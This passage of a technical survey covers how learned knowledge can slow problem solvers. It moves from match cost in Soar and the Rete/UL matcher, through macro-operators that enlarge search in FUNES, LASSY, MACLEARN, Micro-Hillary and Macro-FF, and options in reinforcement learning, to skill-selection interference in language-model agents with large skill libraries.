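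In the experiments, learning with restricted chunks cut the time for the Eight Puzzle from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds and for the grid task from 19.8 to 3.1 seconds. Soar needed more chunks to cover the same situations (86 instead of 11 in the Eight Puzzle and 142 instead of 17 on the grid), and Tambe and colleagues picked the extra training problems by hand. In a more realistic test, both versions learned as they worked through 20 random Eight Puzzle problems. The restricted version made more decisions but finished faster on every problem.

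Programmers also lose some convenience, because they can no longer give Soar an unordered set, such as "the blocks on the table", and have to arrange it as a list or some other structure. Converting a 450-rule program for configuring computers took two days instead of the expected week or two, but that program used only four such sets and had never formed a chunk that was slow to match.

Tambe and colleagues rejected PRODIGY's approach of measuring each rule and deleting the bad ones because Soar cannot inspect its own stored rules. They also distrusted any fixed mechanism that would override those rules. For example, a time limit on matching could block a rule that controls an external device just when it is needed.

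### Is the expense a defect of learning?

Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, call a rule expensive if using it takes more computation than the problem solving it was learned from. They argue that rules become expensive because the learning procedure discards information that had kept the original computation low. To find out what it discards, they added a standard form of explanation-based learning to Soar, broke the procedure into stages, and worked out how much computation the half-finished rule would need at each stage. The amount increased in three places.

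The biggest loss is the control knowledge. Explanation-based learning normally leaves control rules out of its explanations because they affect how quickly a solver finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct. Leaving them out makes the learned rule more general, but on the grid, the control rules kept the search to a single path. Without them, the learned rule describes every path of the right length, and the matcher looks for them all.

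Learned rules also make the matcher repeat work that Soar avoids in ordinary problem solving by merging duplicates. When two routes lead to the same point, Soar normally records that point once and continues from it once. Within a single learned rule, the routes stay separate, so the matcher extends both.

Finally, the procedure flattens the problem solving into one long list of conditions. Suppose Soar can establish in five ways that a shelf is free and in four ways that a box is light enough to lift. Checking these separately gives nine results, but with a flat list the matcher may pair each of the five with each of the four and get 20. In one of Kim and Rosenbloom's examples, the original problem solving took 43 partial matches, while the flattened rule took 48, 50 or 64, depending on the order of its conditions.

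Their modified procedure keeps the control rules, the merging and the structure. They prove that a rule learned this way never needs more partial matches than the problem solving that produced it, provided Soar uses the rule in the same situation. In a new situation, the rule may keep Soar from using a quicker method, as Tambe and Rosenbloom pointed out. The proof also excludes some features of Soar that can make learned rules too general, and it covers one rule at a time, so it doesn't limit the total number of partial matches across many rules.

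The bound is on partial matches, so Kim and Rosenbloom also measured running time on a few tasks. On grid problems with six-step paths, the standard procedure made Soar eight times slower than it was without learning. With seven-step paths, it made Soar about 80 times slower. With the modified procedure, both sets of problems took less than half as long as without learning. One standard rule from the grid problems had as many as 3,989 partial matches at a single condition, while its modified counterpart never had more than 4. On the four-queens task, the standard version generated more than eight million partial matches for one rule and ran out of memory before it finished learning. The modified version solved the queens problems three to four times faster than Soar without learning.

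These results are good evidence that much of the slowdown is avoidable, since the same episode can yield either a harmful rule or a useful one. But "defect" describes some of the losses better than others. Failing to merge duplicates and flattening the structure seem to bring no benefit, while dropping the control knowledge lets the resulting rule apply more widely. Kim and Rosenbloom acknowledge that keeping this knowledge can make rules more specific, and they had not worked out how many more rules Soar would then have to learn.

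The choice between the two remedies depends partly on what guarantee a system needs. The restricted language limits the work of matching every rule, whether Soar learned it or a person wrote it, to a small multiple of the rule's length. Kim and Rosenbloom's method lets programmers write rules as they like, but it only guarantees that a learned rule is no slower than the search it replaces, so a rule learned from a slow search may also be slow.

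### The average growth effect

Many rules that are each quick to match can also slow an agent down. After Soar learned its 142 restricted chunks in the grid task, matching took about twice as long per action as before, although no single chunk took long to match. Tambe and colleagues call this the average growth effect. A twofold slowdown is tolerable when learning has removed most of the steps, but a program that keeps learning for years might acquire hundreds of thousands of rules.

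In 1992 Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell studied what happens on a larger scale. They used Dispatcher-Soar, a program that works out how to get a message to the right people in an organization, such as everyone involved in marketing a certain project. It looks up who can contact whom in an external database, which described 61 people. The program started with 1,819 hand-written rules, and they had it solve 200 random problems while learning continuously. It learned 10,112 chunks, at a steady rate of about one for every six decisions.

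With all its chunks, the program made only a seventh as many decisions on ten separate test problems as it had without them. But the time per decision, initially 1.28 seconds, rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks. If decisions on the test problems slowed at the same rate, the program still solved them about five times faster than before learning. On that trend, though, each decision would take nearly five times as long with 100,000 chunks, and the program would need ever larger reductions in the number of decisions to compensate.

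Only 10.3 percent of the chunks ever fired on a later problem, partly because those learned near the end had few problems left to fire on.

Doorenbos and colleagues could not explain the slowdown. They had expected the matcher to produce more partial matches as the rules accumulated, but the number per decision stayed flat and even fell slightly. They tested several explanations, and none accounted for the extra time.

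### How the Rete matcher works

The explanation was in the matcher, which uses a method called Rete. The simplest way to match rules is to test every condition of every rule against every known fact whenever anything changes. Rete avoids most of this work by storing intermediate results.

Suppose a delivery robot has a rule with three conditions: the job is to deliver parcel *p*; parcel *p* is for person *q*; and person *q* is in room *r*. For each condition, Rete keeps a list of the facts that match it, ignoring the other conditions. The first list might hold "the job is to deliver parcel 7", the second every parcel's addressee, including "parcel 7 is for Ana", and the third everyone's location.

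Rete combines these lists in order, at points called joins. One join combines the job with the addressee and stores the partial match "deliver parcel 7, which is for Ana". The next join adds Ana's location, which completes the match, and the rule can fire. If Ana then walks to another room, Rete updates the list of locations and repeats only the last join. Rules that begin with the same conditions share the lists and joins for those conditions, so Rete does that work once.

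Now suppose the robot has learned 1,000 rules that include the condition "person *q* is in room *r*", each following different earlier conditions. Whenever someone changes rooms, Rete sends the new fact to all 1,000 joins and tries to combine it with the partial matches stored there. Nearly all the joins have no partial matches, because the earlier conditions of their rules don't currently hold. Checking an empty join is quick but can't produce a match, and the number of these wasted checks grows in proportion to the number of rules.

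Wasted visits explain the puzzle in Dispatcher-Soar. They produce no partial matches, so counting partial matches does not detect them. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) attributes almost all of the slowdown in that program to these visits.

### Right and left unlinking

*Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) introduced a simple remedy. One of its test systems had learned 113,938 rules. Rete stops sending new facts to a join while the join has no partial matches waiting, and resumes when one arrives. This is called right unlinking because diagrams of the network show facts entering a join from the right. Rete still finds the same matches, since the skipped visits could not have produced any. With this change, two systems could learn over 100,000 rules without slowing down much.

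Right unlinking made the matcher about three times faster for Assembler, a model of a person putting together circuit boards, but the matcher still became very slow as the number of rules reached 35,000. Most of Assembler's learned rules start with the same few conditions and then test for a particular slot on the board. Whenever those shared conditions hold, Rete passes the partial match to a separate join for every slot it has rules about. Since Assembler deals with only a few slots at a time, most of these joins have an empty list of facts, and passing the match to them is wasted work.

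Left unlinking is the mirror image of right unlinking. While a join's list of facts is empty, Rete stops sending it partial matches.

The two methods conflict when a join has neither facts nor partial matches. If Rete cut both links, nothing could reach the join again, and the rule would stop working even when all its conditions held. Doorenbos solves this by keeping the link to whichever side became empty first and cutting the other. Apart from possible one-time extra work when Soar adds a rule, no other way of combining the two methods leaves fewer wasted visits. In theory, the remaining visits could still slow the matcher by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of joins.

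In practice they hardly matter. Doorenbos tested the combined method, later named Rete/UL, on seven Soar systems, none of them designed for the purpose. They included a scheduler for a windshield factory (Merle), a model of how people learn job scheduling (Sched), a classifier of radar images (Radar), and two versions of a program that learns concepts from examples (SCA-Fixed and SCA-Rand). The table gives the average number of join visits each time a fact changed.

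| System | Rules | Visits with something to combine | Wasted visits, plain Rete | Wasted visits, right unlinking | Wasted visits, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 105,308 | 15 | 2,215 | 503 | 0.1 |
| Dispatcher | 115,962 | 20 | 1,248 | 14 | 0.2 |
| Merle | 102,048 | 23 | 7,562 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Radar | 105,385 | 10 | 1,571 | 88 | 0.1 |
| SCA-Fixed | 108,799 | 7 | 2,303 | 1 | 0.2 |
| SCA-Rand | 106,853 | 14 | 2,338 | 5 | 2.3 |
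| Sched | 117,386 | 22 | 4,020 | 44 | 0.2 |

With plain Rete, matching time increased with the number of rules in all seven systems, and many runs became so slow that Doorenbos had to stop them early. With both kinds of unlinking (Rete/UL), five of the seven passed 100,000 rules without a significant increase in matching time. Doorenbos (1995) reports in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* that Rete/UL ran roughly 100 times faster than plain Rete with 100,000 rules in each system.

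### What still slowed down

Matching time still grew about 2.8-fold in SCA-Rand and 2.5-fold in Merle. In Merle, each visit to a join seems to have taken longer as the rules accumulated. The problem in SCA-Rand is more instructive because a related program, SCA-Fixed, stores its facts in the same form and learns the same kinds of rules but did not have it.

SCA-Fixed always uses the same features of an example, so all its rules test the same features in the same order. If the first feature is colour, and there are twelve possible colours, Rete has up to twelve branches at that level, but an example has only one colour, so it follows only one of them. SCA-Rand picks features at random. Some of its rules start with colour, some with size and some with shape, so a single example can satisfy one branch for each of up to twelve features. The same thing happens at the next level, so the partial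 matches multiply. Unlinking can't help here, because these visits find something to combine.

This shows how hard it is to predict matching time from a system's design. Restricting the rule language, as Tambe and colleagues did, prevents any single rule from being very slow to match, but a large collection of rules can still be slow because the total time also depends on how much the rules have in common.

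No matcher can help much when most of the rules apply. Doorenbos gives the example of a program with a separate rule for each possible lottery number, of the form "if today's winning number is not this one, then…". All but one of the rules match every day, so even listing the matches takes time proportional to the number of rules.

Despite these exceptions, faster matching weakens the case for deleting rules, because it raises the utility of each one. Doorenbos argued that relying on selective learning and forgetting alone would keep programs from ever acquiring the vast amounts of knowledge they need. Rete/UL greatly reduced or eliminated the utility problem in the seven test systems, but all seven were Soar systems whose individual rules mostly took little computation to match. Kim and Rosenbloom expected Doorenbos's methods to carry over to the modified matcher that their nested rules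 need, but they had not yet tried the combination.

Unlinking also doesn't change the program's behaviour, because Rete/UL finds the same matches as Rete. Soar fires the same rules and makes the same decisions, only sooner. If a chunk leads Soar to a long solution when a short one exists, a faster matcher won't prevent it. With macro-operators too, Doorenbos notes, the way a program uses its learned rules affects their utility even when matching them takes little time.

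## When learned shortcuts enlarge the search

A fast matcher lets a program quickly find which stored elements apply, but the program still has to try them. Markovitch and Scott note that indexing reduces matching time but does not address the larger branching factor, which they consider a much more serious problem. A macro-operator can shorten the solution, but it also adds an option at every step where it applies.

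Suppose a solver has 3 actions at every step and the shortest solution takes 12 steps. Blind search covers about 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 sequences. Adding five learned macros raises the number of options at each step to 8. If three macros in a row solve the problem, the search covers 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 sequences. If no macro helps, the solution still takes 12 steps, and the search covers 8<sup>12</sup>, or about 69 billion.

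In general, suppose there are *b* actions and *m* macros, and the macros cut the solution from *d* steps to *d*′. They pay if (*b* + *m*)<sup>*d*′</sup> is less than *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, which means

*d*′ < *d* × log *b* / log(*b* + *m*).

With five macros the limit is 6.3 steps, so the macros have to cut the solution to 6 steps or fewer. The more macros the solver has, the more they have to shorten the solution.

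| Macros stored | Options per step | Longest solution at which the macros still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 steps |
| 1 | 4 | 9 steps |
| 5 | 8 | 6 steps |
| 20 | 23 | 4 steps |

The losses are also much larger than the gains. If the five macros reduced the search to 512 sequences on almost every problem but were useless on one in 129,000, the extra search on that one problem would cancel the savings on all the others. A solver can guard against this by alternating between a search with macros and one without, which at worst takes about twice as much work as the better search alone.

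This calculation applies to a solver that keeps no record of the states it has visited. A solver that records them explores each state at most once, so the extra options add much less work, but it may run out of memory. Many macros also apply only in certain states. The calculation is therefore close to a worst case, though some real programs have come near it.

### Deleting macros at random

*The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (Markovitch and Scott, 1988) reports experiments with a program that learns to find its way through a state space. Most of the knowledge the program acquired had negative value, even though it was correct and came from solving similar problems.

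The program, FUNES, stored macros and then deleted some of them. In one experiment, it scored each macro by how often the solver used it and how much search it saved. Deleting the low-scoring macros made the solver much faster. Markovitch and Scott then repeated the experiment with macros deleted at random, which worked just as well.

They attribute this to redundancy. After FUNES had learned many macros, it had many routes between the same states. Removing some macros reduced the number of options but left other routes in place, so solutions stayed short.

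A made-up case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a solution has three stretches, and the solver has ten interchangeable macros for each stretch plus 3 basic actions. It then has 33 choices at each step, so a three-step search covers 33<sup>3</sup> = 35,937 sequences. If the solver deletes 15 of its 30 macros at random, the chance that at least one stretch loses all ten of its macros is about 3 in 10,000. In nearly every case, the solution still takes three steps, and the search covers 18<sup>3</sup> = 5,832 sequences, less than a sixth as many.

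The success of a deletion rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule can tell good macros from bad ones. The relevant test is whether it does better than deleting the same number at random. The FUNES result doesn't mean that random deletion is generally safe, since losing half the macros would hurt performance in a store with only one for each stretch.

### LASSY's four experiments

LASSY's stored facts were a harder case, because deleting them didn't make the program faster than it had been before learning.

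LASSY speeds up a Prolog interpreter. A Prolog database holds facts, such as "John is a parent of Mary", and rules, such as "X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y". To answer a question, the interpreter treats it as a goal and tries each fact or rule that might prove it. Rules usually produce further goals. When a goal fails, the interpreter backtracks to its last choice and tries the next alternative.

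Whenever the interpreter proved a goal, LASSY stored the result as a lemma. Suppose John is a parent of Mary, and Mary is a parent of Alice. After working out whose ancestor John is, LASSY has three lemmas: John is an ancestor of Mary, Mary is an ancestor of Alice, and John is an ancestor of Alice. From then on, the interpreter tries the lemmas before the original database.

Markovitch and Scott tested this on a database of about 50 rules and several hundred facts, which described their laboratory's computer network and helped non-experts find faults. They measured work by counting unifications, the interpreter's attempts to match a goal with a fact or the head of a rule. In the first experiment, LASSY kept all 117 lemmas from its 25 training problems, which doubled the work on the 20 test problems. Because Prolog's indexing kept matching fast, they attributed almost all of the increase to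 extra branching.

In the second experiment, LASSY rejected lemmas that had been easy to prove, on the theory that they could save little work. Rejecting those that had taken fewer than 10 or 100 unifications helped slightly, but the program was still much slower than with no lemmas. A threshold of 1,000 brought performance back to about the no-lemma level, but by then LASSY was keeping only 19 lemmas, too few to have much effect either way.

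In the third experiment, LASSY learned all 117 lemmas and then deleted them in batches of 12, starting with the least valuable. It estimated a lemma's value as the work its proof had taken, divided by an "age" that rose steadily and halved each time the interpreter used the lemma. Again, performance returned to its original level only after LASSY had deleted almost all the lemmas.

The biggest improvement came when LASSY deleted the second-to-last group, so some of the lemmas it had rated most valuable were causing most of the harm. Performance had got worse just before that, which suggests that LASSY had deleted some useful lemmas while keeping the harmful ones. Frequency of use was a poor guide to a lemma's value because the interpreter also used lemmas heavily in searches that failed.

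### The backtracking explosion

Markovitch and Scott separated the test questions by outcome and found that lemmas helped on questions that had an answer but were extremely harmful on those that had none.

They explain this with a simple route-finding program. It has learned a macro that jumps from B to C, and it now has to get from A to D, which lies beyond C. It reaches B, jumps to C, and finds D without repeating the search between B and C. But if it has to get from A to E and no route exists, it must try every possibility before giving up. It jumps from B to C and searches everything beyond C. When that fails, it backtracks to B, finds C again by the original route, and searches everything beyond C a second time.

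One macro doubles the work beyond it, and each additional macro in a row doubles it again. Markovitch and Scott call this the backtracking explosion. In their example, a user asks whether machine 12 is linked to machine 42, which is on a separate network. Machine 12 is at the start of a chain of nine links. Without lemmas, the interpreter follows the chain once and reports failure. With a lemma for each link, it can establish every link in two ways, from the lemma or from the original rules, so it tries all 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 ways to reach the end of the chain.

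A lemma is harmful here because LASSY adds it to the rules that produced it instead of replacing them with it. The interpreter can't detect that those rules will only lead back to the same result. Checking whether a state has already been visited would prevent some of the repetition, but Markovitch and Scott judged that the checks take a lot of computation, and the program would still waste time applying the macros.

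The same lemma can be very useful for one question and very harmful for another, so a decision to keep or delete it permanently has to average the two effects. In the fourth experiment, LASSY kept all its lemmas and chose when to use them. During training it recorded how often each type of goal succeeded. A goal's type was its relation plus which of the arguments were already known, so "who are the ancestors of Mary?" had the same type whatever the person's name. If a new goal's type had succeeded less than half the time, LASSY switched off lemmas for that goal and all the subgoals below it.

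With this rule, the program was 2.5 times faster than without lemmas, on the same training and test problems that had produced the twofold slowdown. Intermediate thresholds worked best. With a threshold near zero, LASSY used lemmas where they did harm, and with one near 100 percent it hardly used them at all. The rule takes one table look-up per goal, so it adds little computation.

This crude estimate has a large effect, but the result comes from one database and 20 test questions, drawn in the same way as the training questions. The estimate would be less reliable if users began to ask about different things. Markovitch and Scott also acknowledge that some other rule for refusing or deleting lemmas might have worked, even though the two methods they tried failed. The network example makes it hard to see how, because each of those lemmas is good or bad depending on whether the question has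 an answer.

### MACLEARN

Other programs were designed to avoid the problem by storing fewer macros. *A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) describes MACLEARN, which solves puzzles by best-first search. It scores each state by how promising it looks and always continues from the most promising unexplored state.

Such scores sometimes mislead the search, because the way to the goal can pass through states that look worse, and the search wastes time on other states before it tries them. MACLEARN looks for peaks, which are states that score higher than both their neighbours on the path, and proposes the sequence of moves from one peak to the next as a macro. The macro then lets the search cross the lower-scoring states between them in one step.

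MACLEARN rejects a proposed macro if it duplicates an existing one or is too long, since long macros tend to need conditions that rarely hold. After a series of problems, the experimenter can also have it delete every macro that has not appeared in a solution.

Iba tested this on peg solitaire, in which the player jumps one peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole, removes the jumped peg, and tries to finish with one peg. On two small boards, learning macros made the first attempt slower. A second attempt with the learned macros took about as long as search without them, and deleting the unused ones roughly halved that time. On a harder board, MACLEARN found a solution with macros but had found none after 20,000 seconds without them.

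MACLEARN failed to solve two boards, including the standard 32-peg board, when it attempted them separately, both with and without macros. It solved them only after working through a sequence of easier boards and keeping what it had learned. After 15 of its 26 macros were removed, it solved the standard board in seven steps, exploring only eight states. Without macros, a solution takes 31 jumps.

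On one small board in the same sequence, MACLEARN took 15 seconds when it learned its macros from scratch, but 179 seconds when it started with macros from the previous board. Deleting unused macros removed most of the slowdown.

Iba also varied the tests for accepting macros. One test, specific to peg solitaire, required a macro to leave its pegs in a single connected group. MACLEARN solved the standard board only when this test was on. Without it, a few unhelpful macros misdirected the search and added options without bringing it closer to a solution. The success therefore depended partly on a rule Iba wrote for this game, as well as on the general method.

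Results on sliding-tile puzzles were just as sensitive to how freely the program proposed macros. Under the looser of two definitions of a peak, macros from smaller puzzles made the Fifteen Puzzle, the four-by-four version of the Eight Puzzle, considerably slower to solve. Under the stricter definition, the program could solve it only after learning from the smaller puzzles. MACLEARN ended up with 11 operators, one basic slide and ten macros, which were enough to solve the five-by-five puzzle and 20 random variations of it.

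Iba attributes the difficulty mainly to best-first search, which tries every available operator on every state it explores. Each new macro therefore adds work at each state.

### Storing only the ways out of dead ends

Micro-Hillary, a later program, changes both the search and the rule for storing macros. It uses hill-climbing, which moves to the first state it finds with a lower, and therefore better, score and does not go back. A local minimum is a state from which no single action leads to a lower score. When Micro-Hillary is stuck in one and no stored macro gets it out, it searches more widely until it finds any state with a lower score. It stores only the sequence that led from the local minimum to that state.

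Extra macros do far less harm in hill-climbing, because at each step the program tries every option at most once and then commits to one. In the earlier example with 12 steps, adding five useless macros would raise the number of options tried from 36 to 96, whereas in blind search it raised the number of sequences from half a million to 69 billion. In hill-climbing, adding macros multiplies the work by a constant instead of increasing the base of an exponential.

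The table compares three rules for choosing macros, each used by the same hill-climbing program on the Fifteen Puzzle. The figures are averages over 100 training runs. Work is the number of times the program applied a basic move while solving a test problem.

| Which sequences become macros | Macros learned | Average length in moves | Work per test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a local minimum to the first better state | 14 | 8 | 688 |
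| From one local minimum to the next, as in MACLEARN | 104 | 110 | 1,281 |
| From any state, through worse ones, to a better state | 42 | 8 | 1,396 |

Before learning, the program needed 221,552 moves per problem, so all three rules helped enormously. Storing only the shortest way out still halved the remaining work. MACLEARN's rule does badly here because each macro the program learns removes a local minimum, which leaves the remaining ones further apart. Later macros therefore get longer and apply less often. (Iba's own program had a length limit to prevent this.)

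Micro-Hillary trained on puzzles from three by three upwards and stopped learning new macros at about six by six. It could then solve puzzles as large as 50 by 50. With one of the macro sets it learned, solving any solvable *N* × *N* puzzle provably takes at most 288*N*<sup>3</sup> − 301*N*<sup>2</sup> basic moves of search. The program could also solve every puzzle without macros in time proportional to *N*<sup>3</sup>, but the constant in the proven bound would be hundreds of millions of times larger.

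These results depend heavily on the scoring function. The function used for the table effectively makes the program place the tiles row by row, so it meets similar dead ends in every puzzle. A more common function adds up how far each tile is from its place. It works better for ordinary best-first search, but with it Micro-Hillary learned 730 macros instead of 14 and needed about 17 times as much work per test problem. This function lets the program place tiles in any order, so a way out of one dead end seldom works for another.

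The program's faster search also produces longer solutions, averaging about 150 moves on the Fifteen Puzzle, where the shortest possible solutions averaged 53. Macros don't help a solver that must find the shortest solution. Even if it knows the shortest routes from A to B and from B to C, the shortest route from A to C may not pass through B. The solver still has to rule out all the alternatives, and macros give it more options to consider.

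### Ranking macros by the search they save

Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues (2005), in *Macro-FF*, measured each macro's effect on the search more directly. Their system extends FF, a general planning program, with macros made of two consecutive actions, such as "turn towards the target, then take the picture" in a domain about satellites.

Their simpler method counts how often each macro appears in the solutions to training problems and adds the two most frequent to the planner's list of actions. But the most frequent macros may not be the ones that reduce search the most. In one satellite problem, "take a picture, then turn" occurred twice and "turn, then calibrate" only once, but the rarer macro reduced search more.

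The method they used in the fourth International Planning Competition, in 2004, solves each training problem once without macros and once with each macro. If the planner explores *N* states without the macro and *N*<sub>m</sub> with it, and the solution has *L* steps, the macro's credit for that problem is proportional to

*L* × σ((*N* − *N*<sub>m</sub>) / *N*), where σ(*x*) = 2/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) − 1.

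The function σ keeps one extreme result from dominating, and the factor *L* gives harder problems more weight. For a problem with a 20-step solution and a search of 1,000 states, a macro that cuts the search to 600 states scores about 3.9 points, while one that expands it to 5,000 scores about −19. Even a macro that removed the search completely would score only 9.2. The formula therefore penalizes harm more heavily than it rewards savings, which is appropriate because extra branching can add far more states to a search than a macro can remove. Macro-FF keeps the macros that score better than a hypothetical macro that saves 1 percent on every problem.

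Macro-FF also limits how it uses macros. A macro such as "turn, then take a picture" can apply to many combinations of satellite, camera and target, but only a few of these lead towards the goal. At each state, FF already solves an easier version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. Macro-FF tries a macro only if all its actions appear in the solution to that easier problem.

Macro-FF won three of the seven domains it entered, but macros do not explain all three wins. They greatly reduced the search in the satellite domain and raised the number of problems solved in Optical Telegraph from 13 to 25. In PSR, the third domain it won, Macro-FF solved 29 problems with or without macros in later tests. Botea and colleagues attribute three additional solved problems there to a faster way of recognizing repeated states.

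Even these carefully selected macros hurt performance on some problems. In one version of Pipesworld, a domain about moving liquids through pipelines, the planner solved four new problems with macros but failed on three that it had solved without them. In another version, it gained two and lost one. In the satellite domain, adding the two most frequent macros directly to the list of actions reduced the search but made the planner run out of memory on three problems, because it prepares every possible use of every action in advance.

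The ranking tests macros one at a time, so it ignores how they affect each other. It can also be slow. Training took from 8 seconds in the satellite domain to 70 minutes in one version of Pipesworld. An earlier system by the same group avoids the repeated runs. In *Learning Partial-Order Macros from Solutions*, Botea, Müller and Schaeffer (2004) estimate a macro's saving from the number of states the planner explored between the macro's first and last actions when it originally found that sequence, and add up this figure over all the macro's occurrences. They also propose comparing how often the planner tries a macro with how often the macro ends up in a solution, which would expose a macro that repeatedly misdirects the search.

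### Options in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The counterpart to a macro in this field is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined mathematically. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, an option can respond to what happens while it runs. For example, an option for walking to a door can steer around a chair. According to *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026), "option" and "skill" are now synonyms in deep learning.

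Sutton and colleagues stated that their results did not depend on any particular answer to the "macro-utility problem", so their framework leaves open which options are worth having. Like a macro, each option adds a choice whose value the agent has to learn. In a building with 100 locations and 4 basic moves, an agent that learns a separate value for each move in each location has 400 values to learn. Adding eight options that are available everywhere raises this to 1,200.

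Options also change where an agent goes while it explores at random. Suppose it starts at the left end of a corridor and the reward is ten squares to the right. If it picks left or right with equal probability, and stays put when it walks into the wall, it needs 110 moves on average to find the reward. Now add an option that takes it back to the left end, and let it pick each of the three choices equally often. It needs 32,835 choices on average, because it keeps returning to the start before it gets far. If the option led to the right end instead, the agent would need about three choices.

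An option can make exploration hundreds of times slower or dozens of times faster depending on where it leads, and an agent that has not yet found the reward can't tell which kind it has. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) studied how options interact with random exploration. They considered exactly how such abstractions improve learning to be poorly understood at the time.

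*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) showed, mathematically and in experiments, that skills help less in environments where solutions are less compressible. A set of solutions is compressible if the same sequences of actions keep recurring, so that naming a few of those sequences makes all the solutions shorter to write down. The analysis covers environments without randomness, where reward is rare and the agent has a finite number of actions.

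The branching calculation at the start of this section can be read the same way. Picking one of 3 actions takes about 1.6 bits of information, so a 12-step solution takes 19 bits to write down. Adding five macros raises the number of choices to 8, so each step takes 3 bits. A solution made of three macros takes 9 bits, while a solution that still has 12 steps takes 36. The macros reduce the search exactly when they make the solution shorter to write down, which again means the solution must have six steps or fewer.

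More recent experiments show that useful options don't have to slow learning, though how an agent describes its situation also matters. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an agent that had only basic actions with four agents that also had options they had discovered. The four agents' options told states apart by the outcomes of action sequences. The sequence length ranged from one to four across the agents, with longer sequences giving more detail.

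All four agents with options learned faster than the agent without them. Performance was best with sequences of length three and worse with length four. The longest sequences added four times as many features, and the researchers think this split the environment into more distinct states, each of which the agent had to learn separately. More detail can therefore help an option fit its situation more precisely, but it can also reduce how much the agent reuses what it has learned.

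## Confusion among similar skills in a growing library

An extra macro-operator gives a search program more options to try. A language-model agent chooses skills by their names and short descriptions, so adding a skill can make it overlook one it already has. Selection interference occurs when the right skill is in the library, but the presence of other skills leads the agent to pick a different one or none.

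Selection interference changes which knowledge an agent finds, while match cost only makes the agent slower. It can happen even when every skill in the library is sound, so it differs from correctly choosing a skill that turns out to be bad. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks, and a new skill raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points on ten of them. On 15 others, the agent now opens the new skill, which doesn't help, instead of an older one that would have raised its chance by 30 points. On average, the new skill adds 2 successes and loses 4.5, so it has negative utility. Testing it only on the ten tasks it suits would not reveal the loss.

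*Skill++* (2026) describes two forms of this interference. In substitution, the agent picks a similar new skill instead of the right one. For example, if an agent has a skill for writing AI papers and a user installs one for biology papers with the same name and description, the agent may use the biology skill for an AI paper. In crowding, new skills take up the few places in the agent's selection. In one experiment, a model chose correctly for 115 queries when the skills they needed first became available. It failed on 62 of those queries once the library had grown to 731 skills, although neither the model nor the older skills had changed.

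### Choosing from a list of up to 200 skills

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) measured how well models choose a skill from libraries of different sizes. Li created 200 artificial skills, five in each of 40 categories, with descriptions such as "Calculate the sum of the given numbers". For each trial, Li drew a library of 5 to 200 skills at random, showed the model the list and a task, and asked it to name the one correct skill.

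Accuracy was above 90 percent with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20 percent with 200. Li fitted the curve

accuracy ≈ *α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)<sup>*γ*</sup>),

where *N* is the number of skills, *α* is the accuracy in a small library, *κ* is the size at which accuracy has fallen to half of *α*, and *γ* sets how steep the fall is. The half-accuracy size was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li calls the decline a phase transition, but the fitted curve is fairly smooth. For GPT-4o-mini it gives about 90 percent at 20 skills, 72 at 50, 45 at 100 and 20 at 200.

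Larger libraries in this experiment also contain more near-duplicates. A skill has on average 0.4 others from its own category in a library of 20, and four in the full library. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its members would score 20 percent with 200 skills and about 39 percent with 100, which is close to the fitted values. With 20 skills it would score about 83 percent, and the real models did better than that. Li also thinks the decline probably comes from the growing number of confusable pairs.

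Li tested the effect of similarity by giving each skill zero, one or two competitors with similar descriptions but different operations, such as computing an average instead of a sum. Without competitors, both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly every time, even from 20 skills. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and one competitor for each, accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70 percent and GPT-4o-mini scored 37 percent, whereas the fitted curve predicts about 85 percent for GPT-4o-mini with 30 skills. The half-accuracy size therefore depends on how similar the skills are and is not a fixed capacity of the model.

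A longer list also means a longer prompt, and Li did not separate the effect of extra text from that of extra options. In another experiment, Li put every skill's full instructions in the prompt, at about 30, 100 or 300 tokens each. With 150 skills, the longest version was about 40,000 tokens longer than the shortest, but instruction length had no clear effect on accuracy. Prompt length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the instructions came from templates and may have been easy to ignore.

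Both models date from 2024 and were far behind the best models by 2026. The finding about similar descriptions may well carry over to newer models, but there is little reason to expect the same half-accuracy size.

### Distinctive descriptions

If similar descriptions cause the errors, a library's owner can try to write more specific ones. Li recommends replacing a phrase like "process data" with, for example, one about computing a rolling seven-day average.

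*Skill++* automates this with a method of the same name. When a new skill arrives, a language model rewrites its description using the skill's full text, beginning with what sets it apart from the most similar earlier skill. The method also adds a list of related tasks the skill does not cover, and makes the name more specific if it overlaps with an existing one. It does this once per skill and does not change earlier descriptions.

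The main test used 198 programming queries that each needed three to five skills. With 731 skills in the library, Claude Haiku 4.5 selected every skill it needed for 36.4 percent of queries with the original descriptions and for 76.3 percent with the rewritten ones. The average gain across five models was 23.1 points.

In this test, the method rewrote the descriptions of only the look-alike skills added to the library. The skills that the queries needed kept their original descriptions. The result is therefore good evidence that careful descriptions of new skills protect older ones, but weaker evidence that an agent will find a rewritten skill when it needs it. If the new description is too narrow, the agent could miss the skill.

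Better wording also helps only if the selection method detects the difference. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) tested specialized retrieval systems on pairs of sibling skills, including 118 queries where the siblings differed in a field or parameter. The systems put a suitable skill among their top three results for 86 to 95 percent of these queries, but they both included a suitable skill and left out the conflicting sibling for only 2 to 7 percent.

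### Agents that open no skill

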